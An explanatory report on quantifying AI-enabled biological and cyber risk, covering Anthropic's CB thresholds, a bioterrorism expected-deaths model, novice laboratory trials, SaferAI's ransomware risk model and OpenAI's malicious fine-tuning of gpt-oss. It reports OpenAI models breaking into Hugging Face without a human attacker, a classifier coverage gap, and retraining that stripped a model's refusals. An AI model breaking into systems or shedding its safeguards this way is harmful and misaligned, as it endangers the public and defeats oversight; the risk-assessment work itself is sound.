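In September 2026, sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, though it said it was difficult to be fully confident. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two virology tasks, both above the 0.8 threshold. As with Opus 4, Anthropic was acting on a cautious assumption about known weapons rather than a demonstrated ability.

It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Such ratings depend heavily on who asks the questions. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

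Another exercise came closer to testing whether AI can replace scarce expertise. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialists' teams did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

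Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is some evidence that a model can substitute for specialists, though there were only five teams and they were designing a defence rather than a weapon. Anthropic gave more weight to the model's faults, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an experienced user would catch. Those errors are a bigger obstacle for amateurs than for the teams that CB-2 describes, which would include trained scientists. In an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, MCNAIR pointed out that the finding depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations.

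Anthropic released the next versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable still has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos.

These arrangements reduce risk only where the safeguards are running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025, when it introduced ASL-3, until April 2026, its blocking classifiers had not covered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and that many of the firms that vetted them could not have screened out even a novice attacker. Anthropic searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It nevertheless raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", although its test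 results for the models had not changed.

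## Lone attackers and epidemics: from a test result to expected deaths

Anthropic based its limit for the Opus 4 planning trial partly on a probabilistic model of real-world harm, but it published little about how that model worked. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), written for the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, sets out such a model in full. The model converts a possible trial result into expected deaths per year.

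It covers attacks in which a single person or a very small group makes a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. Righetti chose this threat because an epidemic could kill far more people than most other biological attacks. He also thought non-experts probably cannot carry out such an attack today, so AI could make more of a difference.

### The six quantities in the model

The model multiplies six quantities, each with its own sources:

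- Actors: the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. Righetti took US data on degrees and household wealth and scaled them up to the world.
- Laboratory success: the share of these people who could make the virus in a working laboratory if nobody stopped them. He combined an earlier published estimate, a survey of experts, and error rates in other technical work such as surgery.
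- Operational success: the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police. He used databases of terrorist plots, along with records of major heists and of plots to kill US presidents.
- Intent: the share who would try in a given year. He compared past bioterrorism cases with other rare kinds of violence, such as mass shootings.
- Escalation: the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts and left out much of the reasoning because it was sensitive.
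- Deaths: the number of people such an epidemic would kill, based on records of natural epidemics.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues conducted the survey for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). They questioned 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

Righetti made separate estimates for biologists with a PhD and laboratory experience, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and for everyone else. He assumed that about half of attackers give up each time the work takes twice as long, so only 8% of those willing to spend a month would carry on for a year. But the survey implied that most of the science graduates who now succeed would need at least six months. AI would change the total much only if it helped beginners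 succeed before they lost interest.

### From a trial result to a yearly chance

Righetti asks what would happen if AI crossed two thresholds. AI would cross the first if a randomised trial showed that it added 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months, for example by raising it from 1% to 11%. It would cross the second if graduates using it wrote attack plans that a panel of national security judges scored at 7 out of 9, or "satisfactory". In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

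He then adds some changes that neither test would measure. He assumes that AI would double PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and raise everyone else's to 1%. He also assumes that people without a PhD would be twice as likely to try, because they would expect a better chance of success.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
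| Could make the virus, without and with AI | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.05%, 1% |
| Would also succeed outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| Resulting releases per 1,000 years | 5.9, 11.7 | 1.6, 34.3 | 0.3, 10.4 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. Without AI, 1% of the 20 million graduates, or 200,000 people, could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, would also succeed outside the laboratory. If 0.03 in a million of them try each year, they cause 1.6 releases per 1,000 years. (Some tables in the GovAI report give slightly different figures for this step and label them as the share who would be caught, but the calculation treats them as the share who succeed.)

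Together, the three groups cause about 7.7 releases per 1,000 years without AI and 56 with it. Righetti estimates that one release in five would become an epidemic, which gives a yearly chance of about 0.15% without AI and 1.1% with it. His own results are almost the same. He gets 0.15% without AI (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.05% with it (0.15% to about 13%).

AI also changes who the likely attackers are. Without AI, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected releases, even though graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. AI raises the graduates' share to about 60%.

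The planning threshold does not change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset because the extra people who could now make a virus would be less capable on average than the few who can do so today. If AI helped only in the laboratory, the operational success rate would presumably fall.

### Why the reported deaths are lower than the arithmetic suggests

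Righetti estimates that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. At a 0.15% chance per year, that comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. With AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, but he reports 14,000, with an interval from 1,200 to 305,000.

The difference comes from his Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The headline figure is the median result. Most of the ranges are lognormal, with a long tail of high values that pulls the average well above the median.

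The range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. For a lognormal range with these ends, the median is 1 million, the square root of their product, and the average is about 2.7 million. The 2.5 million figure is therefore close to the average. Multiplying 0.15% by the median instead gives 1,500, much nearer to the reported 2,000. Rounding and the exact shapes of the other ranges could explain the remaining difference.

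This matters because "expected deaths" normally means the average. If three simulation runs gave 1,000, 2,000 and 30,000 deaths, the median would be 2,000 but the average would be 11,000. If the final results are also roughly lognormal, the published intervals imply an average of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year without AI and perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 with it. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should in principle use the average. But the average depends heavily on the most extreme runs, for which there is the least evidence, so the median is more stable.

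### Which assumptions matter most

If only the trial result changes, with graduates' laboratory success rising from 1% to 11%, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 0.47%. The rest of the increase, to about 1.1%, comes from Righetti's assumptions about people outside the trial and about motives.

Intent matters even more. For PhDs, the 90% range runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. Without any AI, moving only this number from the low end to the high end raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 0.05% to 1.2%. The uncertainty about this one small group's intent is therefore as large as the whole estimated effect of AI.

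The comparison between the two scenarios can be more reliable than either estimate. If intent were ten times higher in every group, both estimates would be about ten times higher, and AI would still multiply the risk by about seven. That ratio can change if the error affects only one group. With the highest rate of intent for PhDs, who are already fairly capable, AI would multiply the risk by less than three.

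Righetti also found that ability and intent compound each other. Raising graduates' laboratory success alone to 10% left the total below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their intent alone to one per million left it below 33,000. Making both changes pushed it above 100,000.

He also considers AI that can help discover new viruses. This raises the yearly chance only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes such epidemics would kill four times as many people.

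### What the reviewers estimated

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They entered their own ranges in an online version, saw the result, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from it.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without and with AI | Deaths per year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15%, 1.05% | 2,000, 14,000 |
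| Median of the 11 reviewers | 0.1%, 0.6% | 2,000, 8,000 |

The reviewers' median interval for deaths with AI was 550 to 250,000. Among the six experts alone, the median chance tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median number of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

The reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning before giving their estimates, so these are not independent of it. Righetti accepts that the draft may have anchored them, but thought it worthwhile to give them more information. The reviewers also disagreed strongly, which the medians do not show. For several quantities, some reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap.

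### Testing novices in a real laboratory

When Righetti wrote the GovAI report, he knew of no public study of how well non-experts do laboratory work. He later became a senior author of the 153-participant trial, which CSIS contrasts with the stronger results for written protocols. The few earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were short.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided the participants into two groups. Both had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

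Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI were more likely to reach the step than people without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

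Most of the participants were STEM bachelor students, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. They therefore resembled the group that matters most in the GovAI model. The GovAI scenario requires a gain of 10 percentage points, and the trial showed a loss of 1.4. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about -10 to +7 points, so a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models looks unlikely, although the trial had only nine successes in all, too few to be sure.

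Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely for the three core tasks together. Applying that ratio to graduates in the GovAI model raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 0.15% to 0.16%. Even the top of the interval, 2.35 times, raises it to about 0.20%.

The trial differed in some ways from the test Righetti had specified. Participants had less time, but the researchers supplied the materials, simplified some of the work and did not require anyone to carry out the whole process. They also paid the participants, who attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. Most attackers in the GovAI model would give up sooner. The 6.6% success rate in the internet group therefore does not show that the model's 1% is too low.

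### Whether the trial understates what AI can do

Novices do much better with AI when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience did the coding tasks.

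Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that wrong advice partly explains the contrast. Another explanation is that AI cannot teach practical skills. They studied a task in the laboratory trial that began with choosing components, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most seemed to have failed at the practical work.

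According to the participants' notebooks, many had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right components and the right method, so the success rate in the practical part could be as high as 41%, rather than 21%. But the people who chose correctly may also have been more able, so the others might have failed even with the right components and method.

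Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so the trial is a poor guide to current models. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti gave other reasons why such trials might underestimate real attackers. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to it never showed it a picture of their work. Outsiders may also need months to build useful tools around a new model.

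He proposed running large trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict real performance. The cost, $1.9 million for this trial, was less of an obstacle than finding people to run them. But trials this large cannot keep up with releases, and developers launched four new frontier models during this one. A delay of some months is tolerable if a developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

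### How well experts predicted the result

Risk estimates depend heavily on expert judgement because there are so few past attacks to study, and the trial was a rare chance to check that judgement. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome.

| | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with AI |
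|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. Specialists may forget how hard their work is for beginners. The result is a reason to be cautious about expert estimates of laboratory success, including those behind the GovAI model. It is less relevant to estimates of intent, which the trial did not test.

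The result changed people's views of the overall danger only slightly. The 65 respondents who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak caused by humans in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of people without it. In that case, their median estimate was 0.7%.

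That is much less than the sevenfold increase in the GovAI model, even though the forecasters considered a gain of 20 points rather than 10. The two estimates may still be compatible, because the forecasters were estimating a broader risk that included laboratory accidents, and better help for novices would affect only part of it. If lone attackers accounted for a fifth of the total risk, a sevenfold increase in that part would multiply the total by 2.2.

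### Objections to the model

In late 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. It argued that finding out whether AI increases the risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Righetti supplied a detailed threat model, and the laboratory trial later tested one part of it.

The lack of data is still a serious problem. Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic of this kind, so we cannot tell from history whether to expect one every 100 years or every 10,000. Multiplying six estimates can also make guesses look like measurements. Righetti replies that people will have to make decisions about AI under this uncertainty anyway, and that a simple model lets them see where they disagree. Readers can enter their own assumptions in the online version. This is a good reason to use the model to organise a debate,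 but not to trust the total.

Intent is the hardest quantity to estimate, because public records may miss attempts that police stopped or attackers abandoned. Righetti gives the poison ricin as an example. About eight public incidents in the United States this century suggest a rate of one every three years, but some experts believed the true rate was more than ten a year. Attackers also copy one another, so one well-publicised case could make the historical rate obsolete. Righetti suggests governments may be able to narrow the range with secret information. He gave more weight to historical comparisons than to the survey, in which some answers seemed unreasonably high.

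Jackson and colleagues object to risk models that treat the steps of an attack as independent. Righetti partly avoids this assumption by estimating operational success only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, since such people are likely to be unusually capable. He makes the adjustment by judgement, without a formal correlation.

The model also leaves out governments, larger groups, chemical weapons and agents that do not spread from person to person, all of which Righetti says need separate analysis. The result therefore covers only part of the biological risk from AI. Because the model assumes that developers add no further safeguards, its result is better understood as an estimate of how much harm safeguards could prevent on this one route than as a forecast for any particular product.

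### Comparison with OpenAI's definition of severe harm

Righetti concludes that AI that crossed both thresholds would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He estimates 12,000 additional deaths a year, a loss of roughly $100 billion at about $8.75 million per life, a value based on US government practice. The number of deaths clearly meets the definition, although the dollar figure, which excludes illness and lost economic output, falls short of "hundreds of billions".

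However, OpenAI's definition covers the size of a harm but not its likelihood. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would count as severe even if it were almost impossible. If we counted expected deaths instead, the 2,000 a year that Righetti estimates without AI would already be "thousands". To decide when AI has made the danger unacceptable, a developer also needs to say how large an increase it will tolerate, which the definition does not do.

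Righetti thinks an increase of this size calls for "action, but not overreaction". He recommends targeted safeguards, such as filters on dangerous biological requests, that preserve most of AI's benefits for medicine. In his post for METR, he says developers should build and test these safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because this can take months.

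## Nine cyberattack scenarios: from benchmark scores to expected damage

Nobody has caused an epidemic of the kind Righetti modelled, but criminals launch cyberattacks on companies every day, and governments and security firms publish figures on the damage. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses such figures to model nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates how much damage each kind causes in a year without AI, and how that would change as models solve harder benchmark tasks. In principle, a developer could then convert a benchmark score into expected financial damage.

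### The six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method. The researchers' lists allowed 560 combinations. They kept nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate.
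3. Estimate the factors without AI, mostly from past attacks.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, in this case benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a simulation.

The formula for a scenario is

*expected damage per year = A × n × p × D*

where *A* is the number of attackers (a gang counts as one), *n* the number of attempts each makes per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *D* the damage from a success. The researchers separate *A* from *n* because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

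To estimate *p*, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 aims attackers pursue, such as getting into a network or gaining administrator rights. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so they multiply together each step's chance of success, given that the previous one worked.

| Attacker | Attack |
|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing emails, then altered invoices that redirect payments |
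| One to three criminals | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion |
| One to three criminals | Theft of passwords for sale to other criminals |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a company's servers with traffic |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against a large company |
| State-level group | Sabotage of a regional electricity company |
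| State-level group | Sabotage of a large electricity company |
| Top unit of a leading state | Theft of designs from a weapons manufacturer |

An expert reviewed each set of figures for the world without AI. To check that reviewers did not simply approve what they saw, the researchers gave one of them twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

### A ransomware gang without AI

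Murray and colleagues publish full workings for one scenario. In it, a gang breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-facing software, copies its data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

They start with about 700 criminal groups that use ransomware supplied by others, and assume 200 of them are this size. They estimate that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both copy and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

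They estimated the number of attempts each gang makes per year in three ways. They got 150 from the members' working time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep a gang together, and they settled on 200. To get 350, they assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. With the lower success rate they eventually calculated, the same method would have given nearly 550.

That success rate comes from nine uncertain steps:

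| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Exploring the network | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Keeping control of the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the systems | 80% |
| **All nine** | **6.4%** |

They estimate that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000, which brings the damage to about $0.8 million. The total is

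10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

As a check, they calculated that each gang would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If everyone in the business earned at that rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

The formula multiplies its four factors, so modest changes in each can have a large effect on expected damage. If AI raised each factor by a quarter (an invented figure), expected damage would be about 2.4 times as high. An expert who overestimated each factor by a quarter would overestimate the damage by the same multiple.

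### How experts connected benchmark tasks to damage

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, and nine accepted. In a Delphi study, participants make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the method to 1963 and describes later versions as standard in high-stakes fields.

For each question, the experts imagined that the gang had full access to an AI, and that a certain benchmark task was the hardest it could solve more than nine times in ten. The AI could also solve every easier task. The experts then estimated, for example, the gang's chance of getting into the network. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two extremes.

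For the ransomware scenario, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates per round. To save time, the researchers left out steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, since AI can add little to any one of them. But the ransomware scenario has four such steps, and if AI made all four certain to succeed, the attack's chance of success would rise by 71%.

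A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the human panel covered only this one. For the others, the researchers simulated experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. The estimate for each factor depends on one benchmark, which is sometimes a poor match for that factor. For instance, the estimate of how many victims pay a ransom depends on a Cybench score, because some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography. Many of the human experts found it hard to infer anything about ransom negotiations from that score.

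Placing a real model on the scale was also difficult, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent, which had found five flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved two of those and three much harder ones. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect.

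The simulation works like Righetti's, except that each run takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together instead of mixing them with an optimist's low ones, so the results reflect the experts' disagreement more accurately.

For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of damage with the AI of October 2025 range from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year (5th to 95th percentile), with a most likely value of $103 million. This value is the peak of a lopsided distribution, so it cannot be compared with the $102 million figure without AI, which comes from simple multiplication. With an AI that could solve the hardest task chosen from each benchmark, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

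### What the estimates showed

Based on the simulated experts' estimates, average expected damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients.

The estimates fell in only two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could slow down or mislead attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. The decreases may therefore be partly a product of the method, and the narrower, more symmetrical ranges could also have made some of the increases too small.

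At the highest level of ability on the two benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher again. The increases came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a higher chance of success or more damage per attack in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought fear of the police would hold gangs back. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, so a threshold that covers only help for novices could miss much of the danger.

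As the tasks became harder, the human experts disagreed more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of new gangs that might form has no obvious limit.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human panel's by only 6% on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times as large as theirs. If the human panel is right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

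The human estimates also had problems. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure for attacks without it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Even a panel that agrees can be wrong, as the virologists were about the laboratory trial with novices. Murray and colleagues point out that no objective data link a benchmark score to any of these factors, so nobody can yet say which panel was more accurate.

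They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggest using the results for comparisons, such as which risks to deal with first. Even those comparisons need some caution, because the five simulated experts were the same model with different instructions and may have made the same mistakes.

### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not change their behaviour. Both assumptions tend to raise the estimated damage. The second is especially doubtful because the same AI models can also repair software. In May 2025, Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* reported that OpenAI's Codex CLI could fix 90% of the flaws in its tests but exploit only 32.5%. For Anthropic's Claude Code, the figures were 87.5% and 57.5%. The researchers expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true, but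 the risk model could include defence and so far does not.

SaferAI summarised the work in a forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A commenter, Fabien, questioned whether multiplying narrow estimates works at all. He suggested describing a new model to experts in detail and asking them how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for effects the formula leaves out. For example, a very profitable attack would attract many more attackers, and heavy losses would make companies spend more on defence.

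The researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question makes each expert imagine a different scenario. A single total also would not show where the risk comes from. They agreed that the model's inability to represent such reactions is probably its biggest drawback, and that they had not tested whether their method gives better totals. They would like to use both methods and compare the answers. That seems right, since asking for the total takes little effort and would show whether the experts believe the product of ten narrow estimates.

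The choice of scenarios also favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues mentioned an AI agent as a possible new kind of attacker, but expected such scenarios to be a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker. None of the nine scenarios would have covered this incident, although one incident does not show that the expectation was wrong.

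### What saturation did to the mapping

Cybench was a reasonable choice in 2025. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those Anthropic ran in 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench, so it no longer meets SaferAI's requirement that even the best models score well below the maximum.

Models had more room to improve on BountyBench. The best score the researchers could use was 12.5%, but the public ranking did not include newer models, so the true best score in October 2025 was probably higher. Mythos Preview's high score on CyberGym, an easier kind of test, suggests that models have since closed much of the remaining gap.

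Five of the ten factors in the ransomware scenario depend on Cybench, including the chance of spreading through a network and the cost of recovery. The mapping now gives every leading model the same estimate for each of those five. If BountyBench is saturated too, the estimated damage cannot rise even if the models improve. Mythos Preview's ability to exploit unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems is beyond the top of the scale.

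Saturation could also make it possible to test the risk model, because the experts' 2025 estimates for a hypothetical AI may now apply to real ones. Researchers could compare the predicted damage with actual losses. The comparison would be difficult because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and defenders used it to repair their software, and the risk model doesn't include either factor.

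Harder tests are available, such as Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which has models work on real systems because success on established benchmarks has made it harder to judge how much risk the strongest models pose. In one challenge, a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information on a mobile device. SaferAI plans to add evidence from simulated networks, incident records and transcripts of models at work, but each new indicator requires another round of expert estimates. Open-ended searches fit the present method particularly poorly because it needs a fixed list of tasks ordered by difficulty.

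### Ranking defences and new tests

The model may be more useful for deciding what to work on than for predicting total damage. Companies already use threat models to decide which tests to develop, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. A quantitative model can also show which missing test would reduce the uncertainty most.

In SaferAI's results, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. However, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on, and AI increased the damage most for phishing. A good test of this ability would probably improve the estimates more than another set of hacking puzzles.

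The estimates suggest that AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Under the formula, halving the chance that an attacker succeeds at any one step halves the expected damage. The best step for defenders to spend money on is therefore the one that is cheapest to make harder and that better AI will not make easy again, which may not be one of the steps where AI helps most. The simulated experts repeatedly named two such barriers: dividing a network into isolated parts and keeping backups offline.

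### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

SaferAI argues more broadly that capability thresholds do not measure risk, so a developer cannot tell how much its safeguards reduce risk or whether they are enough. Ziosi and colleagues agree that safeguards are harder to justify when they are not tied to specific ways harm could happen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would raise the damage from one kind of attack from $100 million to $400 million a year, and that the developer's filters prevent 90% of the increase. That leaves an extra $30 million a year, while weaker filters that prevent half of the increase would leave $150 million. Either set of filters could satisfy a rule requiring "strong safeguards". To decide whether the weaker filters are good enough, the developer needs an estimate of the damage and a limit on how much is acceptable.

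Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, the researchers know they have to revise something. A prediction that AI will "significantly" help attackers is much harder to refute, and the SaferAI post argues that companies can easily reinterpret such wording when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological weapons lends this some support, although the company tightened its safeguards anyway.

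The main reply is that no risk estimate is reliable enough to base a binding decision on. Koessler and colleagues took this view in 2024, and SaferAI's results support it. The upper end of the ransomware estimate for 2025 is about 200 times the lower end. A limit of $500 million a year would fall well inside that range, so the estimate could not show whether a model had exceeded it. A developer could also choose whichever panel gave the more convenient answer. By contrast, two laboratories that run the same benchmark in the same way should get similar scores.

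A capability threshold does not remove this uncertainty, because someone still has to decide which score is dangerous. Anthropic gave little public explanation of how it made that decision for the Opus 4 planning trial. When the reasoning is public, critics can object to a specific assumption, such as that 30% of victims pay.

SaferAI's post compares AI today with nuclear safety in 1975, when the US regulator published WASH-1400, its first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the study, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with similar faults. The regulator later set a benchmark of less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.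 This history is a good argument for building risk models early, but not for relying on the first ones to make decisions. AI may also be the harder case, because attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their behaviour to get around safety measures.

Risk thresholds can help to set capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues proposed. Murray and colleagues describe how this might work. A regulator or company would set a limit for a whole category of harm, work out what share of it each modelled scenario represents, calculate how strong the safeguards must be to stay below that share, and test whether they are that strong. The risk model could also produce a rule such as "above this score, we are 90% confident that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". Developers would still act on a test score, but the reason for choosing the threshold would be public.

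Another option is to look for safeguards that work under many estimates. Ziosi and colleagues describe this approach, which planners use for climate and disaster risks, but note that it is largely untested for frontier AI. It suits SaferAI's results because the human and simulated experts disagreed so much about the size of the damage. If a filter is worth using even on the lower estimate, a developer can adopt it without deciding which panel was right.

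## OpenAI's open-weight models: risk compared with what is already available

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, as open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters, run them privately and change them. OpenAI cannot monitor those copies, filter dangerous requests to them, add other safeguards or take them back. Before the release, it therefore tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger model, and whether the result would be more dangerous than the open-weight models already available.

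### Testing under an attacker's conditions

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to match their tests to the abilities of the attackers they expect. An amateur might use well-known tricks to get around refusals, while a skilled group could remove the restrictions.

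To assess the risk of gpt-oss, OpenAI imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers then trained the model as this attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, such as finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles. They did not release the retrained versions.

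Retraining made a much bigger difference in biology. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training on that skill. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

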